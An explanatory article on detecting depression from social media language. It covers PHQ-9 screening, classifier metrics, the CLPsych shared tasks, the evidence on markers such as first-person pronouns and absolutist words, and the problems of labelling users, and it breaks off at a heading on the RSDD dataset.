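# Detecting depression and other mental ill-health from social media posts: the CLPsych shared tasks and the reliability of language markers

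## What does it mean to detect depression from someone's posts?

Detecting depression from social media means estimating from people's posts whether they have a depressive disorder or how severe it is. Computer scientists and psychologists have worked on this since the early 2010s, mainly with posts from Twitter and, later, Reddit. They have also applied the same methods to anxiety, eating disorders, schizophrenia and suicide risk. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from open competitions. The Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych), a recurring meeting of language technologists and clinicians, runs some of the most influential ones.

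### What clinicians mean by depression

The World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Depression* describes the disorder as a persistent low mood, or a clear loss of pleasure or interest, with symptoms that last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep and appetite often change, people have trouble concentrating, and many feel worthless or hopeless about the future. WHO distinguishes depression from ordinary ups and downs, and duration is much of the difference. WHO estimates that 332 million people had depression in 2021.

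No laboratory test exists for depression. A clinician talks to the patient and checks the answers against a list of symptoms, often the one in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. The DSM names nine symptoms and requires at least five of them over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Researchers who need a firm diagnosis use a formal interview. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician asks standard questions but may probe further, and judges whether each symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads a script word for word. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, described fully structured interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid.

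Interviews are slow, so most clinics and studies use questionnaires first. The PHQ-9 has nine questions based on the DSM symptoms of depression. People rate how often each problem bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The usual cut-off for further assessment is a score of 10 or more. *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* summarises a pooled analysis of 100 studies and 44,503 participants that compared this cut-off with semi-structured interviews. The questionnaire identified 85% of the people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it.

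Clinicians use the nine-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) for different purposes. Screening is an inexpensive check on people who may not have asked for help, and it identifies candidates for diagnosis. Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues (2010), in *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, tested the PHQ-9 for screening by recruiting 1,338 people in the waiting rooms of seven Dutch general practices, whatever the reason for their visit, and comparing their scores with a diagnostic interview. Diagnosis is the judgement that follows screening, and it has to rule out other explanations. Monitoring tracks change in one person over time, and a shift of five points on the PHQ-9 counts as clinically relevant. A program that only reads posts cannot ask follow-up questions, so it could offer screening or monitoring at most. Some abstracts in the field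 use "diagnose" where "screen" would be more accurate.

### From posts to a prediction

Take an invented user, Ana, and three invented posts:

- "Awake at 4 again. I can't get my head to stop." (posted at 4 a.m.)
- "Cancelled on everyone tonight, told them I had a cold." (early evening)
- "That penalty was a joke, the ref needs glasses." (afternoon)

A researcher first collects Ana's posts, many more than three and ideally with her consent. The researcher then needs to label her as depressed or not. Perhaps she filled in the PHQ-9 and scored 14, which puts her in the "depressed" group. Often nobody has given her a questionnaire, so the researcher uses a proxy label, an online behaviour, such as stating a diagnosis, that stands in for an assessment. The researcher also needs control users, people he or she assumes don't have the condition.

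The next step is to turn the text into numbers, called features. The simplest are word counts. Ana's posts contain 30 words, three of which are first-person singular pronouns (I, my, I), so her I-usage is 10%. This measure is crude because it misses the "I" she dropped before "cancelled" in the second post. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It might group "awake" with "tired" and "sleep", and "penalty" with "ref" and "match". The features are then the shares of her writing that fall in each group. Embeddings are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes for pieces of text so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. Ana's first post would get a list similar to that of "no sleep, brain won't shut up", although the two have no words in common.

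A classifier turns the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the plainest, the researcher's software adds up the features with a weight on each and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With invented weights, where *I* is I-usage in per cent and *N* the share of posts written between midnight and 6 a.m.:

$$s = -2 + 0.15\,I + 1.5\,N, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

For Ana, *I* is 10 and *N* is one third, so *s* is 0 and *p* is 0.5. Training means choosing the weights so that *p* is high for people labelled "depressed" and low for the controls. With thousands of features and a few hundred people, some choice of weights will fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so the researcher tests the classifier on people whose posts were not used in training. Testing on new posts from the same people is not enough, because a classifier trained on half of Ana's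 posts and tested on the other half may do well simply by learning her habits.

Studies also differ in what the classifier is meant to predict. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 and found that 47 made predictions about a person. Another 25 classified single posts or groups of posts and then inferred the account owner's mental state from them. That inference can be wrong even when the classification is right. Ana's first post expresses distress, and a program that marks it so is correct whether or not she is ill. Many healthy people have bad nights, and some people with severe depression post only about football.

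Posts can also be used to estimate how common depression is in a population. *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations* (De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz, 2013) proposed Twitter as a complement to health surveys, with finer measurement over time and much larger samples. This use doesn't require knowing whether any particular person is depressed. An estimate for a city can be accurate despite many individual errors, provided the missed cases and false positives roughly cancel out or somebody has measured their rates.

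### What the scores measure

Suppose the researcher tests the classifier on 100 new people, of whom 20 are depressed, and flags everybody with *p* above 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not depressed | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of affected people whom the test flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are depressed, here 14 of 24, or 58%. Precision depends on how common depression is among the people tested, so precision on one dataset is a poor guide to precision on another.

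Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 84% in this example, but a classifier that flagged nobody would reach 80%. Macro F1 separates the two classifiers more clearly. It is the plain average of the two groups' F1 scores, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here F1 is 0.64 for the depressed group and 0.90 for the others, so macro F1 is 0.77. Flagging nobody gives an F1 of zero for the depressed group and a macro F1 of 0.44.

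All of these change if the researcher moves the threshold. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it depends only on how the scores rank people. It is the probability that a random affected person gets a higher score than a random unaffected one. If two depressed people score 0.9 and 0.4 and two people without depression score 0.5 and 0.2, the depressed person has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5.

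Some systems predict a PHQ-9 total instead of a yes or no. Their developers often report the correlation between predicted and true scores, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together along a straight line. A system that scored everybody five points too high would have a perfect correlation of 1 but would place most people in the wrong severity band.

These figures don't measure the quality of the labels. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated. For the PHQ-9, *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites a correlation of 0.84 between two sittings. A reliable classifier would likewise give the same answer for Ana's March and April posts if her health had not changed. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Chancellor and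 De Choudhury note that people who use a depression hashtag may have major depression, or they may be a different group with an interest in the subject. They found hardly any studies that examined such questions about their own labels, and markers such as I-usage or sleeplessness could equally track the wrong group. External validity is whether a result holds for people and settings other than those studied. A classifier can have an excellent AUC on young American Twitter users and be useless for Spanish pensioners on Facebook.

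### The 2013 Twitter study

Psychologists studied the language of depressed people long before social media. In 1982 Oxman, Rosenberg and Tucker showed that speech analysis could distinguish patients with depression from those with paranoia. In 2004 Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker studied the writing of depressed and depression-vulnerable college students with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in fixed psychological and grammatical categories. Such studies mostly used small samples of similar people, and surveys relied on people's memory of how they had felt. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) gave these limitations as their reason for turning to Twitter, where a year of dated posts was already available.

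The Microsoft Research team recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 90 cents each. In the autumn of 2012, 1,583 Americans filled in the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the past week, scored from 0 to 60. They also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory as a check, since someone who answered with care should score high on both or low on both. Of the 1,583, 637 agreed to share their Twitter accounts, and 476 remained after the team removed careless answers and applied its rules about when the depression began. The team then used a CES-D cut-off of 22 to divide them into 171 "depressed" users and 305 others.

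The researchers took all of the depressed users' posts from the year before the reported onset, and all of the other users' posts from the year before the survey. They measured each person day by day: how much they posted and replied, how much of this activity fell between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., which emotion words and pronouns they used, who their contacts were, and whether they mentioned antidepressants. They then summarized each daily series by its average, variance, recent trend and entropy (a measure of irregularity). With age, gender, education and income, this made 188 features. The best classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The team tested it with ten-fold cross-validation, training it on nine tenths of the people and testing it on the remaining tenth, then repeating this until each tenth had been used for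 testing.

The classifier's reported accuracy was about 70%, with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63. Labeling everybody "not depressed" would have scored 64%, so the gain was modest. Most of it came from language. Linguistic style alone reached 68% and vocabulary associated with depression 69%, while posting habits alone reached 55%, worse than that baseline. The published figures are not quite consistent. With 171 depressed and 305 non-depressed people, a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63 would imply an accuracy near 79%, and averaging over many test runs is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

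The labels are a harder problem. According to the paper, all 476 people had reported a diagnosis of depression with an onset in the study period, yet the 305 low scorers are treated as the group with little or no sign of it. Either the paper's wording is loose or the comparison was partly between people who were still unwell and people who had recovered. The claim to predict depression before onset also depends on each person's memory of when it started. Still, the study was unusually careful for its time. The participants had consented, and the labels came from a standard questionnaire. Seven years later, Chancellor and De Choudhury, who co-wrote the original study, still cited it as a model of construct validity.

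### Why CLPsych began to run shared tasks

The hope behind all this starts from a shortage of care. Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, estimated that only 9.1% of people with major depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. The bar was low: a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight sessions of psychotherapy. Coverage was 27% in high-income countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Meanwhile the need has grown. GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026), in *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, put the number of people with any mental disorder at 1.17 billion, almost double the figure for 1990. Posts are plentiful and carry dates, and people write them without being prompted by a researcher, so a program that could read them might find people whom no clinic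 ever sees. (Finding them would not, of course, supply the treatment.)

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, Rebecca Resnik, a clinical psychologist, and Margaret Mitchell of Microsoft Research founded CLPsych, which first met in Baltimore on 27 June 2014 at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In the introduction to ACL's *Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology* (2014), the three organisers argued that language technology could lead to inexpensive screening for the primary-care doctors who see most patients first, and for people who underreport their symptoms, such as soldiers on active duty. They put clinicians on the programme committee and gave each talk a clinical discussant. The ACL call for papers had already listed "a specific topic for a shared task" as a possible result of the discussions.

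A shared task is an evaluation in which organisers give all teams the same data and score their systems on the same hidden test set. The field badly needed shared tasks because results often could not be compared or repeated. If one group reports 70% on its own Twitter users and another reports 85% on Reddit users with different labels, nobody can say which method is better. Only 32 of the 75 studies in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review reported all five of the basics needed for others to repeat the work: the amount of data, the number of features, the algorithm, the validation method and the performance.

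In November 2014 Johns Hopkins University hosted a weekend hackathon where participants explored a first set of Twitter data, and the organisers used it to refine the task. The following year Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015), in *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, aimed to provide "apples-to-apples comparisons". Teams received posts and labels for one group of users and only the posts for another. They submitted a score for each unlabelled user, and the organisers, who alone had the answers, marked the results. By its eleventh edition in 2026, the workshop favoured work on how a person's mental state changes over work that assigns a single final label, according to its ACL call for papers.

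## Which words go with depression, and how strongly?

A language marker is a measurable feature of text, such as the rate of a kind of word, that goes with a condition. Psychologists had proposed most of the markers in this field before CLPsych first met, and many later detectors count them. The best-studied are I-usage and emotion words. Absolutist words such as "always" and "never" have a shorter history, and so do topics that software finds without a fixed word list. Different teams keep finding most of the links between these markers and depression, but most of the links are weak.

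### Self-focus and the word "I"

The usual explanation for the link between depression and the word "I" is a theory of self-awareness that the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg published in 1987. As *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) summarises it, people who lose a source of self-esteem, such as a parent or a partner, turn their attention inward to deal with the loss. Those who can't get out of this state stay preoccupied with themselves, set standards they can't reach, and feel worse for missing them. On this theory, they would write "I" and "my" more often.

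The modern literature began with *Language use of depressed and depression-vulnerable college students* (Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker, 2004), which compared essays by students who were currently depressed, had recovered from depression or had never been depressed. The currently depressed students used more first-person singular pronouns and negative emotion words than the never-depressed students, and slightly fewer positive emotion words. The sample was small, with 31 depressed students and 67 others in Tølbøll's tables. Their average age was 18, and they wrote about starting university.

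Psychologists often express a gap like this as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Later work suggests the true *d* for I-usage is around 0.26. A study with 31 people in one group and 67 in the other would miss a gap of that size more than three times out of four.

Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, pooled 21 studies with 3,758 participants. They sought unpublished results because researchers tend not to publish null findings. The pooled correlation was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). It did not differ detectably between men and women, or between published and unpublished work.

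Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, combined data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany, and registered their analysis plan in advance. The correlation between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns was 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13). It held for "I" and "me" but not for possessives such as "my". It also held when people talked about personal matters, themselves or whatever was passing through their minds, but disappeared when the subject was impersonal. Ana, the invented user from the previous section, complained about a referee in one of her posts, which on this evidence is a poor place to look for the marker.

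A correlation of 0.13 is easy to overrate. Its square is the share of variance that two measures have in common, here 1.7%, so I-usage leaves more than 98% of the variation in depression scores unexplained. To turn the correlation into an AUC, imagine two groups of equal size, one depressed and one not, in which I-usage follows bell curves with the same spread. Then

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = 0.26, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.57$$

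where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. In 100 random pairs, then, the depressed person would have the higher I-usage about 57 times. A cut-off midway between the two group averages would classify 55% of people correctly, and a coin would manage 50%.

Tølbøll's own meta-analysis put the correlation higher, at 0.19, but it covered fewer than half as many people as either of the other two, and its studies' results varied by more than chance would explain, so the larger samples are the better guide. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* (Smrke, Mlakar and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier reviews, similarly found that the link is fairly weak but appears nearly everywhere. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* (Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues, 2025)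 covered 24 reviews, and first-person language was still the most consistent finding about the wording of depressed people.

### Emotion words

The reasoning that links emotion words to depression goes back to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's 1967 cognitive theory of depression. In his account, people prone to depression have negative schemas, habitual ways of interpreting events, which stay inactive until something like a rejection triggers them. They then screen out whatever does not fit and take a bleak view of themselves, the world and the future. If he is right, they should use more negative words and fewer positive ones.

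Tølbøll pooled studies in which researchers compared a depressed group with a healthy one, and studies in which they correlated word use with symptom severity across the whole sample. The table gives both sets of results with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the AUC for each *d*, calculated with the formula above.

| Marker | Gap between groups (*d*) | Correlation with severity (*r*) | AUC implied by *d* |
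|---|---|---|---|
| I-usage | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) | 0.62 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.72 (0.32 to 1.13) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) | 0.69 |
| Positive emotion words | −0.38 (−0.72 to −0.05) | −0.21 (−0.34 to −0.08) | 0.61 |

Negative emotion words have the largest gap between groups but the smallest correlation with severity. If both numbers described the same relationship, a *d* of 0.72 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.34, nearly three times the 0.12 in the table. Part of the mismatch may arise because comparing clear cases with healthy people leaves out everyone in between. But the group figure also comes from only six studies with widely varying results, and Tølbøll found signs of publication bias among them. The seven correlational studies had consistent results and no such signs, so 0.12 is probably the safer estimate.

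Counting emotion words also has a more basic weakness. A program that matches words against a list will score "I can't remember being happy" as positive. Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence against the method in *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*. In a Facebook study by Kross and colleagues, how often people used emotion words did not predict how they said they felt, and how they said they felt did not predict their use of emotion words. Ratings by human readers did predict reported feelings. In another study, counts of emotion words in everyday speech did not predict changes in daily mood. People also manage the impression they make online, and healthy people use negative words when they write about bad things that happen to them.

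Witkowska and colleagues chose a marker closer to the illness, the loss of agency, where agency is the sense of being able to get things done. They used a language model that scores a text from −100 to 100 for how much agency it expresses. "I finally sorted out the spare room" would score high, and "the days just happen to me" low. In 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts about the period after childbirth, posts about depressive experiences scored lower. Experts had judged the posts but nobody had assessed the writers, so the result concerns what people write about when they describe depression. Whether the measure can identify depressed people who are writing about something else is an open question.

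### Always, never, completely

Cognitive therapists have long treated all-or-nothing thinking as one of the distortions that keep depression going. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018), in *In an Absolute State*, tried to measure it by counting absolutist words. They brainstormed more than 300, kept the 22 most common, and asked five linguists and clinical psychologists to sort them. Nineteen remained, including "always", "totally" and "entire". They did not count phrases such as "not completely" or greetings such as "hello everyone".

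They then counted the listed words in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. Absolutist words made up 0.97% of the text in general forums and forums about asthma, diabetes and cancer, 1.45% in both depression and anxiety forums, and 1.80% in forums about suicidal thoughts. Cancer patients are often distressed too, so the low figure in their forums suggests that the words reflect something other than distress. The figures for forums on post-traumatic stress (1.13%) and schizophrenia (1.14%) support that reading.

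The paper reports a *d* of 3.14 for depression forums against control forums, which is too large to be a difference between individual people. The standard deviations were 1.0 for members of depression forums and 0.85 for members of control forums, so the gap of 0.48 percentage points is about half a standard deviation, and the AUC would be about 0.64. The *d* of 3.14 seems to come from comparing whole forums, whose averages vary much less than their members do. The paper uses both scales for the gap between forums for people in recovery and control forums, giving it as 0.37 in one place and as 1.88 to 2.30 in a sensitivity check.

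In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) tested the words in Germany on people with a clinical diagnosis. They recorded 48 people with major depression, 48 with milder symptoms and 48 who had never been depressed speaking about their mood. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of what the depressed group said and 1.60% of what the never-depressed group said. The difference is a *d* of a little under 0.6, close to the forum figure once both are on the scale of individuals. People with milder symptoms were in between, at 2.03%, and did not differ significantly from either group. The most common word on the German list, *ganz*, can mean "whole" but also "quite", which isn't really absolutist.

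### Topics without a word list

A word list can only detect the words its makers thought to include, whereas a topic model finds groups of words in the posts themselves. It treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities, then infers which topics would best account for the words people used.

In *Head versus heart*, Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022) applied 2,000 such topics, learned from more than 20 million Facebook updates, to the posts of 2,986 American adults who had filled in the PHQ-9. People with higher depression scores wrote more about pain, sickness, bad feelings and low self-worth. Those with lower scores wrote more about family and social occasions, and used words such as "birthday", "wedding" and "game". The approach does not start from a theory, so researchers have to explain the results afterwards, and several explanations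 fit. Company may protect people from depression, or depression may keep people at home, so that they have fewer social occasions to write about.

Testing 2,000 topics at a threshold of *p* < 0.01 would produce about 20 significant correlations by chance, so Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The correlations that remained significant were again modest. Among the LIWC categories that correlated with both depression and loneliness, the highest correlation with depression was 0.16.

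### How much text does a stable measurement need?

Some of this weakness could come from poor reliability, because a short text gives an inconsistent measurement of anybody's habits. Suppose that a person's true I-usage is 5%, and treat each word as an independent draw. The standard error of the observed rate in a text of *n* words is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 words and 0.7 for 1,000. A person with unchanged habits will often score 3% in one 100-word sample and 7% in the next. Somebody with a true rate of 5% would produce three or more first-person singular pronouns in 30 words nearly one time in five, so Ana's 10% is no evidence of anything. Real text is worse than the formula suggests, because the word "I" comes in clusters. One anecdote about oneself can contain a dozen.

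This noise shrinks correlations. Suppose people's true rates differ with a standard deviation of two percentage points. In 100-word samples, only 46% of the variation between people would reflect real differences, and a true correlation of 0.20 with depression would appear as 0.14. With 1,000 words, the share would be 89% and the observed correlation 0.19. Measuring rare words reliably takes even more text. In the control forums that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone used, the average member contributed roughly 240 words. For words that make up 1% of the text, chance alone could account for about half of the variation they saw between members.

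Researchers have not agreed on a minimum text length. Witkowska and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 words for automated analysis. In a text that short, a person whose true rate of first-person pronouns is 5% would use one or two. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone required posts of at least 100 words, and Liu and colleagues required at least 500 words from each person.

In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) tested whether markers hold steady from one occasion to the next. They collected eight kinds of text over nine weeks from 218 Australian adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Participants did four tasks several times each: copying out their own text messages, writing imaginary social media posts, keeping emotion diaries and writing essays about their deepest feelings. They did four other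 tasks once, such as writing a holiday letter to a friend. The researchers randomised the order and measured 113 LIWC features.

Features correlated significantly with PHQ-9 scores in only three of the eight kinds of text, and no feature did so in more than one. I-usage did not correlate significantly in any. Participants wrote the imaginary posts four times. Sadness words correlated with depression at 0.26 across all four together, but at 0.18, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05 when each was analyzed separately, and none of these four correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

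The trial was a limited test of the markers. The researchers planned for correlations of 0.3 or more, and recruiting only people with symptoms narrows the range of scores, which shrinks any correlation. They could therefore have missed a correlation of 0.13. The posts also averaged just 62 words, so sampling error alone would make the figures vary, which makes it harder to judge a person's state from a few posts. Earlier studies in the paper's review conflict on whether the writing task matters. In one, depressed people chose the same kinds of words whatever they were describing, while in several others the useful markers depended on what the researchers had asked people to write.

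Even with an average of over 1,100 posts per person, enough to make sampling error small, Liu and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.16 at best. One reason may be that they used each person's entire Facebook history, whereas the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks.

### Depression, anxiety or general unhappiness?

Tackman and colleagues also measured negative emotionality, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, upset and low that psychologists also call neuroticism. Its relationship with I-usage was similar to depression's. When they controlled for negative emotionality, the link between depression and I-usage shrank substantially. The link between negative emotionality and I-usage did not shrink substantially when they controlled for depression. They concluded that I-usage is better understood as a marker of proneness to distress than of depression. *The story of "I" tracking*, a review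 by Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, found a near-zero correlation between I-usage and grandiose narcissism in large samples, which is evidence against the everyday explanation that I-usage reflects self-importance.

*Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns* (Stade, Ungar and colleagues, 2023) uses better clinical data than most studies of this question. Trained interviewers assessed 486 people in Philadelphia and rated the severity of depression and anxiety separately. Of the participants, 228 were in a major depressive episode and 273 had generalised anxiety disorder; 167 of them had both. The researchers analysed only the opening of the interview, where participants spoke about 900 words on average in answer to open questions about their recent problems.

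I-usage correlated at 0.23 with what depression and anxiety had in common. This is higher than the pooled estimates, perhaps because the sample ran from healthy to severely ill and the questions invited people to talk about their troubles. I-usage still correlated with depression when anxiety was held constant, but not with anxiety when depression was held constant. Negative emotion words were more specific to anxiety, except for words of sadness and loneliness, which were specific to depression. The team also tested an existing language-based model of depression, which tracked anxiety more specifically than depression. When Stade and colleagues replaced the severity ratings with yes-or-no diagnoses, no marker specific to depression remained significant, although such labels carry less information.

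These results and Tackman's can both be true, although they look at odds. Stade and colleagues controlled for anxiety, while Tackman and colleagues controlled for a personality trait that makes people vulnerable to both anxiety and depression. Use of "I" can be more strongly associated with depression than with anxiety and still mostly reflect that trait.

Liu and colleagues found 31 LIWC categories whose use went with loneliness, and 27 of them also went with depression. Some overlap was to be expected, since people who score high on one tend to score high on the other (the correlation was 0.55 in their sample). With depression held constant, I-usage, negative emotion words and talk of pain no longer went with loneliness, but using "we" less often still did. The average use of absolutist words was identical to two decimal places in anxiety and depression forums.

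Many studies compare depressed people only with healthy ones. Researchers who train a detector on such data cannot tell whether it is detecting depression, anxiety or ordinary misery.

### Does the wording change when the mood does?

All of these figures compare people with one another. To be useful for monitoring, a marker has to rise and fall with a single person's mood, and a difference between people does not guarantee that. For example, someone may write "I" more often than their friends do in both good months and bad.

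Some evidence suggests that I-usage distinguishes patients from other people better than it tracks severity among patients. In *Me, myself, and I*, a 2015 study, participants recalled sad and happy memories aloud. During the sad ones, I-usage correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.58 among people without depression, 0.46 among patients with anorexia, and −0.03 among patients with major depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports that, in Korean patients with bipolar disorder, negative emotion words and words about death were more frequent with more severe depression, but I-usage showed no association, perhaps partly because Korean speakers often leave the pronoun out.

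I-usage may still help predict later symptoms. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on a study in which patients with depression filled in the Beck Depression Inventory at the start, at discharge and eight months after the first test. Their pronoun use was unrelated to how ill they were at the start, but heavier use correlated with worse symptoms at discharge and at eight months. That would fit a sign of lasting vulnerability better than a measure of current mood. The use of absolutist words in recovery forums also fits this interpretation. Members who felt that they had come out of depression wrote very positive posts, yet absolutist words made up 1.31% of them, closer to the 1.45% in depression forums than to the 0.97% in the controls.

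Bauer and colleagues directly tested how word use and mood change together within a person. They gave 144 participants smartphones that prompted them three times a day for two weeks to rate their depressed mood on an 11-point scale and speak about how they felt. Participants responded about 39 times each. As expected, people who used more absolutist words reported more depressed mood. Within a person, however, more absolutist words in recordings with a negative tone went with a less depressed mood at that moment. More absolutist words also went with a more depressed mood two and three prompts later, roughly 12 to 24 hours on.

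The researchers suggest that sweeping statements may work like avoidance, bringing relief at first and trouble later, but the effects are tiny. By the published coefficients, a person whose average share of absolutist words is one percentage point higher than someone else's reports a mood about 0.3 points worse. When the same person's share rises by one percentage point from one recording to the next, the mood rating falls by 0.04 points, with a delayed increase of about 0.02, and both changes are too small for a therapist to notice. Usage at one prompt also barely predicted usage at the next, with a carry-over coefficient of 0.04. Average usage over the fortnight was correlated with the severity of depression at the end, but it added no predictive value once the researchers accounted for severity at the start.

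Fluctuations in word use have not proved a more consistent marker of depression than average word use. Witkowska and colleagues cite longitudinal work in which larger fluctuations in negative emotion words were associated with more severe depression on Facebook but less severe depression on Twitter.

### Many weak markers together

Developers of detectors can fairly reply that nobody proposes to use one marker on its own. Doctors often combine weak signs, and a model with hundreds of features may predict well even though each feature predicts poorly by itself.

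How well depends on whether the markers repeat one another. Suppose that *k* markers each correlate with depression at *r*, and with each other at *ρ*. The best weighted combination explains this share of the variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{k\,r^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Ten unrelated markers that each have a correlation of 0.13 with depression would together explain 17% of the variance, as much as a single marker with a correlation of 0.41. If the same ten correlate with each other at 0.3, they explain under 5%, and adding more markers of the same kind could not raise the total above 6%. Combining sadness, anger and pain words therefore helps less than you would expect from their separate correlations. The most useful markers to add are those that measure something different, such as when people post or whom they mention.

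Stade and colleagues put all their language features from the Philadelphia interviews into one model and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation. The model explained 14% of the variance in what depression and anxiety share. For two groups of equal size, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.57 for I-usage alone. Language was less useful for telling the two conditions apart. It explained 5% of the variance in depression beyond what anxiety, age and sex accounted for, which would correspond to an AUC near 0.63, and 8% of the variance in anxiety beyond depression.

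O'Dea and colleagues did less well with their narrower sample. They pooled everything each participant wrote, about 1,800 words for someone who completed every task, and their best model explained 8% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores. The best model for the imaginary social media posts also explained 8%, with the help of information such as age and medication. Its predictions missed the true score by 4.4 points on average, close to the five-point change that clinicians regard as meaningful.

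## How do researchers decide who in the data is depressed?

A classifier learns to predict the labels it is given, and the people who assign them have usually never met the users. Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies, some of which combined several sources of labels. The labels came from readers' judgments of posts in 27 studies, community membership or followed accounts in 25, users' own statements in 17, questionnaires in 14, keywords in 10 and medical records in one. In 33 studies, researchers accepted the initial label without checking it further.

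In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 papers published between 2013 and 2021. Of the 119 data sets they could assess, only 16 used information from outside the posts. Twelve of these used questionnaires or participants' own accounts of when they were ill, and four used news reports or data donated by families after a death by suicide.

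### What each source gets wrong

| Source of the label | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated diagnosis | People who are joking, exaggerating or long recovered | Anyone undiagnosed, or private about it | A text search and some reading |
| Forum membership or following an account | Relatives, clinicians, charities | People who never seek out such places | Almost nothing |
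| Readers' judgement of posts | People having a bad week | People who don't write about their feelings | Readers' time, which is expensive if they are clinicians |
| Questionnaire | People with another illness or passing distress | People who play down symptoms or decline to take part | Recruitment, payment and consent |
| Medical record | People with a provisional or outdated entry | People who never sought care | A hospital partner, consent and secure storage |

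The exact rule matters as much as the type of source. One keyword rule in Di Cara and colleagues' review counted people as depressed if they had used the string "depress" more than five times in two weeks and a clinical psychologist who read their posts agreed. Another required only a single tweet containing "depression", with no further check. Researchers who used the CES-D questionnaire also chose different cut-offs, some 22 and others 30, so a person who scored 25 would be classed as depressed in some studies and as a control user in others.

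Even a good questionnaire mislabels many people. The PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. If a team gives it to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, it will flag about 85 of those 100 and about 135 of the other 900, so most of the people labeled depressed will not have the disorder. People's own reports of a past diagnosis are not much more reliable. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, cite evidence that such reports agree only modestly with semi-structured interviews.

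It is possible to work out what these errors do to a score, provided that the mislabelled people otherwise resemble the group they really belong to. Let *a* be the share of the "depressed" group who are not depressed and *b* the share of control users who are. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, a perfect detector would get an AUC of only 0.85. By this reasoning, bad labels make detectors look worse than they are. But the condition often fails. People who announce a diagnosis differ from other people with depression, and people who have never mentioned mental health differ from other healthy people. A detector can learn those differences instead of signs of depression, which raises its score.

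### RSDD, step by step

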